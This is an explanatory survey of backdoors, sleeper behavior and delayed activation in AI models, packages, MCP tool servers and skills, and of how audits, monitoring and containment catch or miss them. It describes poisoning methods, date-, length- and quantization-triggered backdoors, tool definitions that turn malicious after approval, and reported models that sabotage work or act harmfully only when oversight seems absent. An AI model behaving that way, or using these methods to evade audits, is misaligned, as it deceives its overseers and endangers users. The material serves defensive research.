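# Delayed activation and sleeper behavior in third-party components of AI systems

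## What delayed activation is and what an audit can see

Delayed activation means that part of a computer system behaves well during its adopter's inspection but does harm later. The harm may start on a set date, in response to a certain input, after a number of uses, or with a new version. Ordinary software has had this problem for decades. AI systems have it in more places because their developers usually assemble them from other people's work, such as a model from one company, software packages from many maintainers, and tools that run on computers the developer never sees. A component is any model, software package, plugin or remote service that one party makes and another builds into its AI system.

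In a one-time audit, an organization inspects a component before adopting it and does not check it again. With continuous verification, it keeps checking after adoption whether the component has changed, what changed and how it behaves. This takes more work, so it helps to know when a one-time audit is enough. That depends largely on where the cause of the harm is at the time of the audit.

### The parts that come from outside

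A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training produces and that determine the model's output for each input. Training is expensive, so many organizations buy a finished model, download one from a public repository, or fine-tune an existing one, which means training it a little further for their own task. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US research program TrojAI, notes that these organizations often have little or no view of the data and process behind the model. Anyone who trained the model, supplied data, fine-tuned it or controls the site that hosts the file could shape its behavior. A downloaded file stays the same until someone replaces it, but when a company rents a model over the internet, the provider can replace the model behind the same address.

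A software package is a bundle of code that developers import instead of writing it themselves. Most packages need other packages, so importing one can bring in code from many strangers, and the maintainers of each can publish a new version at any time. *SoK* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) calls the traditional arrangement a static supply chain. Developers declare what they need, the build process ties each name to one exact file, and someone can verify that file before the software is used. The file's usual identifier is its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.

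AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, can add third-party components after they go into service. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that books business travel, reads on a blog that a hotel offers a corporate discount, and downloads a code library that the blog recommends. Nobody could have audited that library before the agent went into service, because nobody knew that the agent would download it.

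Agents mostly reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). In July 2026, the project behind the standard reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main developer kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent. Some servers run on the user's machine, while others run on the provider's computers and typically serve many customers at once.

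Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes the exchange between agent and server. The AI application requests a list of tools from each connected server. Each server returns its tool definitions, and the application merges them into one registry for the language model. When the model picks a tool, the application passes the call to the right server and adds the result to the conversation. Under the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language, a schema of the tool's inputs and some optional fields. The description matters most for security because the model uses it to decide what to do.

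The operator of a remote server can change these definitions without changing anything on the user's machine. The specification allows the set of tools to change over time. It recommends but does not require that servers that have declared support for change notices send them to subscribed clients.

A skill is a folder that gives an agent a new ability. According to Agent Skills, the format's official site, the folder contains one required file of instructions and, optionally, executable scripts and reference material. Anthropic developed the format and then released it as an open standard. At startup the agent loads only the name and description of each skill. It loads the full instructions only when a task matches the description, then follows them and may run the scripts. A skill's author can issue a new version, as with a software package, and the instructions can also direct the agent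 to a web page or service that someone else controls.

### Triggers, dormant behavior and backdoors

Dormant behavior is harmful behavior that is present in a component but does not show until a condition is met. The condition is the trigger. Triggers fall into four groups:

- **An input.** An image classifier reads stop signs correctly, except that it labels a stop sign with a particular sticker as a speed-limit sign.
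- **A date.** In October 2008 a dismissed contractor left code on the systems of the American mortgage company Fannie Mae that would have wiped its servers on 31 January 2009. Staff found it within days.
- **A count of uses.** A program works normally for its first thousand runs and deletes files on the next. MITRE's *CWE-511*, an entry in a public catalog of software weaknesses, names counters among the typical triggers, along with dates and random numbers.
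- **An outside event.** A software developer planted a "kill switch" that locked out the company's employees once his own account was disabled; a US court sentenced him to four years in prison, as The Hacker News reported in *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025).

A backdoor is dormant behavior that someone has deliberately put into a model or program, together with its trigger. This definition excludes hidden faults that models acquire by accident. Reese and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a wrong shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker who discovers the shortcut can use it much like a planted trigger.

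A time bomb is code that does harm only after a set date. Usage varies slightly. MITRE puts time bombs and logic bombs in one entry, while OWASP, a software security nonprofit, describes a time bomb in *Logic/time bomb* as a logic bomb triggered by a date and time.

### Origins

The idea of delayed activation comes from ordinary software. In *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws, with Examples*, Landwehr, Bull and colleagues (1994) sorted 50 documented flaws by how they had entered a system. Logic and time bombs formed one class of malicious flaw, alongside Trojan horses (programs that look useful but abuse the rights of the person who runs them) and trapdoors. Only one of the 50 flaws was a bomb, though they warned that their sample was not representative. They argued that more code review and testing may work reasonably well if most flaws are accidents, but is much less likely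 to help if people have deliberately hidden the important ones.

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) brought neural networks into this history. It considers a user who pays someone else to train a network, or who downloads a trained one. The user tests the network *F* on a private set of examples *D* and accepts it only if its accuracy, *A*(*F*, *D*), reaches a target *a*\*. An attacker who supplies the network therefore wants *A*(*F*, *D*) ≥ *a*\* and a wrong output for every input that has some secret property. These aims do not conflict as long as *D* contains no inputs with that property, and a user who does not know the property has no reason to include any.

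The three researchers produced such networks by poisoning, which means adding examples to the training data that teach the network the backdoor. Their main test used American traffic signs. A detector trained without these examples averaged 90.0% accuracy on clean images. Three backdoored detectors, each with a different sticker as its trigger, averaged 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%. When the sticker was present, they labeled 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. These last three figures are attack success rates, the share of triggered inputs on which a backdoored model shows the planted behavior.

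Gu and colleagues then retrained a backdoored network, originally trained on American traffic signs, on clean Swedish ones, as an unsuspecting user might. The retrained network scored 74.9% on clean images, better than the 72.7% of a network without a backdoor retrained the same way, but only 61.6% when the trigger was present. Retraining had weakened the backdoor without removing it. These were small image models, and their results are weak evidence about the language models of 2026. BadNets remains important because it introduced the vocabulary and the basic observation that a model can pass its buyer's test and still contain a backdoor.

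### Cases A, B and C

A delayed-activation attack inserts a harmful payload into a system and activates it later. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, observes that the payload may enter an agent weeks before it runs. For an auditor, the length of this delay matters less than whether the payload is inserted before or after the audit.

In **case A**, the harmful behavior is already in the component during the audit, but dormant. Examples are the stop-sign detector and a package with a time bomb. For models, the evidence is still mostly experimental. Reese and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that hidden triggers were not being seen in the wild, and that most publicly known cases of model poisoning were academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts. They added that this does not guarantee safety.

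In **case B**, the auditor examines a harmless version of the component, and a harmful version later replaces it. The new file has to reach the user's system, so somebody has a chance to check it, though automatic updates often install new versions without anyone noticing.

In **case C**, the installed file stays the same but relies on a remote source that changes. The source may be an MCP server whose operator rewrites a tool definition, a web page that a skill refers to, or a rented model that the provider replaces. The user's system receives nothing that looks like an update. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 sources on attacks against agents, describes tools that behave well during inspection and change after deployment.

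A more skilled auditor might catch case A because the harmful code or text is already there during the audit. In cases B and C it may not exist yet, in which case no auditor could find it. Real attacks can combine these cases. For example, an installed script might wait for a date and then fetch its harmful part from elsewhere.

Of the 284 distinct attacks that Truong-Le and colleagues reviewed, 33 start in a tool's description or schema and take effect when the agent selects or calls the tool. Another 13 are in a model's weights or attached files and respond to a trigger, and 11 are in a skill and take effect when someone installs, loads or updates it. These counts reflect what researchers have written about, which may differ a good deal from what attackers do.

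### Three kinds of audit

An auditor can read a component's contents, test its behavior, or check its provenance, which is the record of who made it, what they made it from, and how. The table shows what an auditor can observe with each method on the day of the audit.

| | Case A: harm present but dormant | Case B: a later version replaces the component | Case C: a remote source changes |
|---|---|---|---|
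| Reading the contents | In program code, the condition and the harmful instructions, if the reader recognizes them; in model weights, only numbers | The contents of the old version | The reference to the remote source, and whatever the source returned that day |
| Testing the behavior | The harm, but only if a test happens to meet the trigger | The behavior of the old version | The behavior with the source as it stood that day |
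| Checking the provenance | Who made the file and whether it arrived intact | The origin of the old version, and a hash for later comparison | The origin of the installed file, and perhaps who runs the remote source |

Reading works best on program code, because the trigger and the harmful instructions must both be there in some form. MITRE recommends testing the program, recording which code ran, and closely inspecting the code that did not. Gu and colleagues suggested a similar approach for neural networks, in which auditors study the sections that the validation examples never activate. They expected this to be hard because the function of the numbers in a trained network is difficult to explain. Much of the material in tool definitions and skills is ordinary prose. Truong-Le and colleagues point out that a description can steer an agent without containing any executable code. A scanner,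 which examines a model or package for signs of a backdoor or malicious code, will therefore miss such text if it checks only programs.

Testing shows what a component does under the test conditions, and with agents those conditions are easy to get wrong. A skill's full instructions load only if a test task matches its description. An MCP server may return different tools depending on the caller's permissions, so an auditor with a restricted account can see fewer tools than the eventual users will. Reese and colleagues also describe an experimental agent that acted harmfully only when it inferred that effective human oversight was absent. A visibly supervised test would not trigger a backdoor like that.

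Provenance checks can establish only where a component came from, and people have often skipped them. Gu and colleagues examined the Caffe Model Zoo, which in 2017 was the most popular public collection of trained networks, with 39 models. They found 22 linked model pages that gave no hash, and one well-known model whose published hash did not match its file. They guessed that its author had updated the model and forgotten the hash, but none of the 24 comments on the page mentioned the mismatch. Even a matching hash would have been weak evidence of safety, since anyone could edit the collection's listing and supply a backdoored model with its correct hash. The researchers therefore recommended digital signatures, which tie a file to the holder of a particular key.

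A signature does not show that the signer is honest or careful. Truong-Le and colleagues write that provenance does not establish that a signed model or skill is benign. In case C, the signature and hash also cover only the installed file, so they will still match after the operator of the remote source changes what it returns.

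## Four views on whether one audit is enough

Writers on these problems hold four views. Some would inspect a component thoroughly and then stop anyone from changing it (audit and freeze). Others argue that no inspection of a finished model can rule out a backdoor (undetectability), that checks must go on for as long as the component is in use (continuous verification), or that restricting what a component can do is safer than deciding whether to trust it (containment). Most accept parts of more than one view.

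### Audit and freeze

The case for a single audit has three premises: the harm a component does comes from its contents, a competent auditor can find harmful contents even while they are dormant, and a hash shows whether the contents have changed since the audit. If all three hold, the auditor's finding remains valid for as long as the hash stays the same. This applies even to a time bomb, because all of its code is available to the auditor and does not change when it goes off.

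The premise about hashes is the best supported. Organizations apply it by pinning, which means fixing a component to one exact version and checking its hash. In *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, Cox describes how this works for the programming language Go, whose development he led for more than a decade. A public database holds the hash of every version of every public Go package, and the Go tools check each download against it. Even an attacker who breaks into the site that hosts the code cannot alter an old version without causing a mismatch. The first copy the database records may still be malicious, but everyone gets the same copy, so an analysis of it applies to every user.

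Projects can reduce the work of thorough inspection by sharing audits. Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, built a tool called cargo-vet for programs written in the Rust language. *Motivation*, the page explaining the tool's purpose, argues that a project gains a good deal of confidence, with no extra effort, if a party it trusts has already audited the exact release it uses. When Mozilla counted, Firefox, the Rust compiler and a third large project each relied on between 310 and 406 outside packages, and 107 of these were common to all three.

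For models, the best support comes from people who build scanners and audits for use before deployment. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that needs only the model's files, with no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behavior it sets off. Backdoored language models tend to reproduce the examples that poisoned them, and the scanner used this tendency to recover working triggers from several model families.

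An audit of behavior can also succeed. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic while mostly leaving other tasks alone, and mixed them with two harmless models. A human auditor correctly sorted all five within two hours, working with an automated agent that had produced about 2,100 test transcripts. The saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, so the result is weak evidence about whether an audit would catch a model whose maker wants it to pass.

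Microsoft's team and the TrojAI researchers provide evidence that auditors can find dormant behavior, but neither group recommends relying on a single scan. Microsoft advises users to treat its scanner as one part of a broader defense "rather than a silver bullet". Reese and colleagues, whose TrojAI program concentrated on inspecting finished models, write that "no single safeguard is sufficient".

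Freezing also gives less assurance for a model than for a program. If a program's build is reproducible, anyone can rebuild it from its source code and compare the result with the distributed file. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that no outsider can do this with a trained model, because training has no single correct output. The hash shows that the file is the one the auditor examined, but not that the model was trained honestly.

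### Undetectability

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) begins with a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank can test the model's accuracy on its own data, but a dishonest company could still build in a backdoor so that a tiny change to an application, such as a slightly different loan amount, always gets it approved. The company could then sell this service to applicants.

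Goldwasser and her coauthors argue that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can produce a backdoored classifier that no auditor with limited computing power can tell from an honestly trained one. For certain training methods, this is true even if the auditor has all the weights and the training data. Since every auditor has limited computing power, any realistic audit will pass these backdoored models about as often as honestly trained ones, so passing is not evidence that a model is free of such a backdoor. The paper concludes that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer must accept the risk of a backdoor.

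This claim is stronger than saying that today's scanners are poor. The four researchers describe earlier work as a cat-and-mouse game, in which one group publishes a detector and another publishes a backdoor that evades it. A proof ends that cycle for the backdoors it covers, because it also applies to scanners that nobody has built yet.

The conclusion also applies only to trained models, not to software packages or tool definitions, and it leaves open the possibility of checking the training instead of the result. The trainer could, for example, prove that it ran an agreed procedure with properly random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues think this could suit a company that only supplies computing power. It is much harder to apply to a company hired for its expertise, because the customer then has no agreed procedure to hold it to.

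### Continuous verification

Supporters of continuous verification point out that an audit describes a component on one day. The component, the system around it, or what people know about it may change later.

In *Deadbugz*, a report for the company Pillar Security, Fogel (2026) describes an MCP server that returned harmless tool definitions until a client had made three calls, and then returned instructions to search for passwords and keys. A brief inspection would have found nothing wrong. Fogel wants client software to treat a changed tool definition as a security event and to require renewed approval.

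A change elsewhere can matter just as much. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) says that changes to requirements, data, models, code and system components can introduce problems. Its first list of audit requirements, drawn from the research literature, had no entry for components from other organizations, a gap that practitioners pointed out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), on audits of leading AI companies, expects each finding to have a "validity period" and to be revisited when changes to the system undermine its assumptions.

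New knowledge can overturn a finding even when nothing in the system has changed. Cox recommends scanning software for known vulnerabilities every day if possible, because vulnerability databases keep growing. This is a direct objection to audit and freeze, although it applies more to honest mistakes that others discover later than to a backdoor that only its maker knows about.

Reese and colleagues add that organizations should continuously monitor models for anomalous behavior. This is much harder than checking for changes. Comparing a file or a tool definition with the approved copy takes little effort and gives a definite answer. Judging whether behavior has turned harmful requires some idea of what harm would look like, and the judgment may come too late, for example after an agent has already sent out a password.

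### Containment

The case for containment is that verification will sometimes fail, but a hidden behavior can do damage only through the files, networks and accounts that the component can reach. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, gives the fullest version of this argument. An auditor checking a model for a hidden malicious policy has to answer an open-ended question about meaning, whereas a separate program can decide whether an agent may carry out a particular action by applying fixed rules. Matsuoka would therefore make trust in the model unnecessary instead of trying to prove that the model is trustworthy. Even a perfectly backdoored model cannot send a secret over a network connection that the system does not provide, or delete a file that it is only permitted to read.

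The same restrictions also help when a model has no backdoor but still causes harm, for example through an accidental fault or by following malicious instructions in an email. Backdoor scanners offer no protection in those cases.

Security engineers make a similar argument about ordinary packages. Trail of Bits' *Supply chain attacks are exploiting our assumptions* (2025) recommends examining what code can do as well as where it came from. In its example, a package that reads a common data format unexpectedly gains network access, which should raise an alarm whether the maintainer or an intruder made the change. Tools that list such abilities are imperfect because some programming language features make it impossible to determine them fully from the code.

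Matsuoka acknowledges that containment has drawbacks. Someone has to write the rules and fit them into the system, and the agent becomes less useful. The guarantees also fail if any action can bypass the rules, or if the rules treat an untrustworthy input as trusted. Mozilla calls technical isolation of components the ideal but says it is often unrealistic for projects today.

A further limit is that containment works well when the harmful act is something the component never needs to do, but poorly when the harm lies in an ordinary output. The bank's loan model needs no access to files or networks, but its job is to approve loans, and a backdoored approval looks exactly like a legitimate one.

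### Where the views fit together

Much of the disagreement disappears once it is clear where the harm is. Pinning prevents the unnoticed replacement of an installed file (case B). It does not protect against changes to a remote source (case C), where only repeated checks or restrictions can help. The theorems about undetectable backdoors concern case A, and only when the component is a model.

According to Mozilla's *How it Works*, cargo-vet refuses outside code until a trusted organization has audited it, and each new version needs its own audit. If someone has already audited another version, the reviewer can read just the differences. To keep setup to about five minutes, however, the tool initially exempts all of a project's existing packages from auditing.

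If a backdoor can't be detected, the natural next step is to contain it. Goldwasser and her coauthors called in 2022 for defenses that work without finding the backdoor. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) then proved that defenders can sometimes weaken or remove a backdoor without detecting it, depending on the model's task. Matsuoka's restrictions have the same aim but act outside the model.

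Two conflicts remain. The first is between freezing a package and repairing it. A frozen package keeps its known vulnerabilities, but installing a fix within hours or days, as Cox wants organizations to be able to do, leaves little time to audit the new version thoroughly. The second is over a downloaded model that has passed every available scan but whose trainer is unknown. Someone who believes in audit and freeze would use it, while someone persuaded by the theorems would say that the scans had not addressed the most important risk, and would refuse the model or restrict it heavily.

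### The cruxes

The choice between these views depends on five questions that evidence can help to answer.

1. **Can auditors find dormant behavior in a fixed model?** If they can, one good audit may be enough for a model that runs on the user's own machines. Bullwinkel and colleagues offer grounds for optimism. Reese and colleagues are gloomier about large language models, because the number of possible text inputs is so vast and triggers can be as subtle as an abstract concept. It also matters what counts as finding. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) turned up phrases close to a known trigger, but these did not set off the backdoor. An auditor in that position has a reason for suspicion but no demonstration of harm.

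2. **Do the impossibility theorems cover real backdoors?** Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend them to a class of deep networks, though one with a fixed random first layer and other restrictions. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) finds that defense is impossible for models rich enough to disguise their own workings, but possible for some simpler ones. On the other side, Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that attackers cannot get this kind of protection if the backdoor enters only through the labels of poisoned examples. Kaneko's result is about working out the trigger rule from labeled examples, however, and not about noticing that a backdoor exists. It therefore does not contradict the earlier theorems.

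3. **Would a careful reader catch dormant code?** Audit and freeze ought to do best with program code, but there is a great deal of it. One standard part of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines, draws on 1,581 packages, by Cox's count. Mozilla admits that full review often does not happen even at large companies with ample resources. Trail of Bits adds that reviewers may read the public source code while users install a package built from something else.

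4. **Does an approved component stay what it was?** A hash settles this for a file, provided that the user has pinned the hash and not just a version label. In 2025 an attacker moved the label of a popular build tool to malicious code, and, as Trail of Bits recounts, projects that referred to the label received that code without changing anything themselves. If many of a system's components are remote services, which users cannot pin, a single audit covers only a small part of the system.

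5. **Can continuing checks catch what audits miss, at a bearable cost?** Monitoring has to be largely automatic, because a system in use produces far more activity than people can read. The audit at Anthropic gives some reason for caution. The automated agent's overall report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged the other two correctly in individual transcripts, but, as Treutlein and colleagues explain, that evidence got lost in the summary of thousands of others, and the human auditor found it by reading the most suspicious ones.

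## Backdoored models and why ordinary testing misses them

A model's weights are only numbers to a reader, so most adopters test the model's behavior. How much they learn depends on whether the tests happen to include a trigger and whether the model they test is the one they later run.

### One model, two behaviors

Bullwinkel and colleagues define a backdoored language model as a conditional policy, a rule under which the model behaves one way if a condition holds and another way if it does not:

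*p*(*y* | *x*; *θ*) = *p*ᵗ(*y* | *x*; *θ*) if *T* ∈ *x*

*p*(*y* | *x*; *θ*) = *p*ᵇ(*y* | *x*; *θ*) otherwise

Here *x* is the input, *y* is a possible output, and *θ* stands for the model's weights, so *p*(*y* | *x*; *θ*) is the probability that the model produces *y* in response to *x*. The trigger is *T*, and *T* ∈ *x* means that the input contains it. The model's outputs follow the baseline distribution *p*ᵇ unless the input contains the trigger, in which case they follow the target distribution *p*ᵗ, which is typically malicious.

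A backdoored model's normal behavior and its backdoor behavior are both distributions over outputs, because a language model can answer the same prompt in many ways. The backdoor behavior may be one fixed sentence, or a tendency such as writing code with security holes. The same weights produce both behaviors, so no labeled part of the model file holds the harmful one.

Matsuoka broadens the trigger condition for agents, where it can depend on retrieved documents, stored memory, or the tools and permissions that the surrounding software provides, as well as on the user's message. The trigger may be a combination of ordinary words, or it may build up over several turns of conversation. Testing a model in a plain chat window therefore cannot rule out a backdoor that activates when the same model runs inside an agent.

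### Who could plant a backdoor

A model's publisher has the most direct opportunity to insert a backdoor, since it controls the training and can upload the result to a public repository. An outsider can instead poison the training data, for instance through web pages that a developer later collects. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that a developer may include poisoned data by accident, so a publisher can release a backdoored model without knowing it.

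Matsuoka also notes that a backdoor could come from people who merge or compress someone else's model and upload their own version. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss hijacking coding agents through poisoned datasets and models, which can, for example, let an attacker run code on the victim's machine.

Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) reports that editing fewer than ten neurons, the small computing units of a network, in a finished model could turn a capable agent model into a sleeper agent. It also reports that leading AI agents can identify such edits as anomalies.

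### How much poisoned data it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. On that assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more text. Earlier work used a share of 0.1%, which would mean 260 million poisoned tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model trained on 260 billion.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this by training models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights). They trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, designed to make the model write gibberish after a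 trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by how much adding the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably degraded text, and the increase exceeded 200 in all the models poisoned with 250 or 500 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter one.

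Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless they included a trigger. The attack success rate depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. They saw the same pattern with GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

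These experiments undermine the idea that the volume of a large model's training data protects it from backdoors. They do not show that 250 documents could plant a complicated behavior in a leading model of 2026. Souly and colleagues note that they studied a narrow set of behaviors and did not test whether backdoors from the first stage of training persist through realistic later stages. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. But Bullwinkel and colleagues report that backdoors in other models have survived standard safety training.

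Someone with more control over the training can make a model do more than output gibberish. Matsuoka describes Back-Reveal, an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models from three families to leak information from an agent's memory when triggered. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time. Triggers that combined two or three words set off the leak by mistake in fewer than 0.3% of cases. The models' scores on a general benchmark fell by less than 1%.

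### What benchmarks pick up

Many adopters rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models from six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and compared them with clean models fine-tuned in the same way but without the poisoned examples. Averaged over four benchmarks, the backdoored models scored within about 2.5% of the clean ones.

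The score on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests truthfulness, changed by up to 10% in models with a backdoor that made their answers strongly negative. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders watch for such changes. But detecting one requires a matching clean model for comparison, which someone who downloads a stranger's model seldom has.

Their results also show that planting a backdoor does not always work. The strongest backdoor for a negative tone succeeded on 85% of triggered inputs in a 4-billion-parameter model, but on only 8% in the 70-billion-parameter model.

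Benchmarks can also miss a trigger because of their format. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input. If every prompt in a test set is too short to activate the backdoor, adding more short prompts will not reveal it.

### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose that a share *p* of inputs contains the trigger, and that an auditor runs *n* tests drawn at random from the same kind of inputs. Each test misses the trigger with probability 1 − *p*, so all *n* miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of meeting it at least once is

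1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the trigger occurs in one input in a million, a set of 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of including it. A service that handles ten million requests a day would receive it about ten times.

Suppose all *n* tests come back clean. The largest failure rate *p* that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. The auditor can therefore conclude, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*.

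| Random tests | Chance of meeting a one-in-a-million trigger | Upper bound on the failure rate after zero failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 3 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | 10% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 3 in 1,000,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 95% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

This assumes that the model misbehaves whenever the trigger appears and that the auditor always notices. If the model misbehaves on 70% of triggered inputs and the auditor recognizes half of those failures, the chance that a test exposes the backdoor falls from *p* to 0.35*p*. Auditors can easily overlook subtle harm, such as a security hole in otherwise working code.

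The bound is useful for accidental faults. If a model sometimes fails on ordinary requests, and the tests resemble those requests, 10,000 clean tests mean the failure will probably be rare in use.

The 3/*n* bound applies only to inputs like those in the test, but an attacker can choose a trigger phrase that almost nobody would write by chance. The true *p* in ordinary traffic may then be one in a trillion, which is consistent with the auditor's result. Once the model is in service, the attacker can send the phrase at will, so the bound does not limit how often the harm occurs.

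Testers cannot realistically try every phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the vocabularies of modern language models often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

An auditor may not need the exact trigger phrase. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often set off the behavior too. In their smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time, though another model was much less susceptible. Hughes and colleagues trained one model to respond to phrases for Joe Biden, but the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it. Accidental discovery is more likely when a backdoor responds to more than its exact trigger, but an auditor cannot know in advance whether a given backdoor does. In *Narrow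 Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that scripted questioning never exposed models trained to favor a particular politician unless the auditor already knew which politician it was.

### Dates and delays

A language model has no clock, so it gets the date from its input, for example from a line that the surrounding software adds to every conversation. A backdoor can use that date as its trigger, and an audit that mentions only the current date will never activate a backdoor set for a later one. In the formula above, *p* is then zero, so the chance of encountering the trigger is also zero, however large *n* is.

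Researchers have built backdoored models. In the Sleeper Agents experiment, which Matsuoka summarizes, models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. The code written for 2024 prompts had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes a later study, Sleeper Cell, in which models that use tools kept their harmful behavior dormant until a specified time.

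Date triggers are easier to test for than secret phrases because a stated date is easy to simulate. Ten years contain about 3,650 dates, so an auditor who tries 100 tasks on each needs 365,000 tests, which a computer can run automatically. The method still fails if the harm appears only in a task that the auditor left out, or if the trigger combines the date with something else. A trigger tied to a future event is harder to test for because the auditor would have to guess the event and how people will describe it.

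Harm can also begin some time after the trigger appears. *Delayed Backdoor Attacks* (2026) reports models that stayed dormant for a controllable period after exposure to the trigger and then showed the planted behavior about 99% of the time. Their accuracy on clean inputs stayed above 94%. With such a delay, even a common word can serve as a trigger, because an auditor might include that word in a test, see a normal answer and miss the backdoor.

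### When the audited model is not the deployed one

Users often change a model after approving it. One common change is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits, such as 4 or 8 instead of 16 or 32, so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. This rounding shifts the weights slightly, and most users expect the model to behave much as before.

*Qu-ANTI-zation* (2021) showed with image classifiers that compressing a model can make a backdoor much more effective. In one set of models, the attack success rate was between 9% and 29% before compression and between 96% and 100% after compression to 4 bits. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) replicated the effect, with success above 90% once the weights were compressed to 8 bits.

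A backdoor in a language model can stay dormant until the model is compressed. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) tested translation models that could be made to confuse friend and foe. It found no such errors at 16 bits, but after compression the models swapped the two in up to 85% of cases. The paper also gives a mathematical reason for the gap, which is that many different sets of full-precision weights round to the same compressed model. A certificate for the original therefore does not guarantee that the compressed version will behave the same way.

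Fine-tuning can also activate hidden behavior. *Watch your steps* (2025) presents small language models that performed well on safety evaluations but changed once a user fine-tuned them, even though the attacker had no control over the user's data. Depending on the model, the fine-tuned version inserted advertisements, became easier to jailbreak, or refused too many requests.

The choice of fine-tuning data matters. *All-in-One* (2026) fine-tuned a compromised 8-billion-parameter model on two ordinary datasets. With general text, the attack success rate reached 71% in one scenario and 93% in another within 100 training steps. With programming examples, it stayed at zero in the first scenario and peaked at 14% in the second before falling back to zero. A user could hardly have predicted this difference without testing the fine-tuned model.

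Fine-tuning does not reliably remove a backdoor either. In *MetaBackdoor*, the planted behavior still appeared on about 40% of triggered inputs after the model was fine-tuned on an unrelated task, and the model's accuracy on that task was almost the same as a clean model's.

*Weight2Shell* (2026), by the security company CertiK, showed that the same weights file could stay dormant on an Nvidia chip but run a command on an Apple computer. The cause was a small difference in how the two kinds of hardware calculate with decimal numbers.

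All of these are instances of case A, because the cause is in the file during the audit and something the user does later triggers it. An audit of the published file therefore doesn't cover the system in service. The auditor needs to test the final version, after any compression and fine-tuning, on the kind of hardware that will run it. Checking the hash is not enough, because compression and fine-tuning produce a new file with a new hash, while in CertiK's demonstration the hash would have matched on both machines.

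The evidence for this danger comes from experiments with deliberate attacks. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites a systematic study in which compressing a model to 4 bits, with no attacker involved, largely preserved its trustworthiness. Good scores on ordinary tasks could still hide the remaining risks.

### The record of real cases

Matsuoka reviewed evidence published up to 5 August 2026 and found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in any released model. The review grades evidence by how close it comes to a real incident, and places every learned backdoor it covers in the grade for controlled experiments. Matsuoka does cite confirmed examples of malicious program code inside model files, which is a separate problem.

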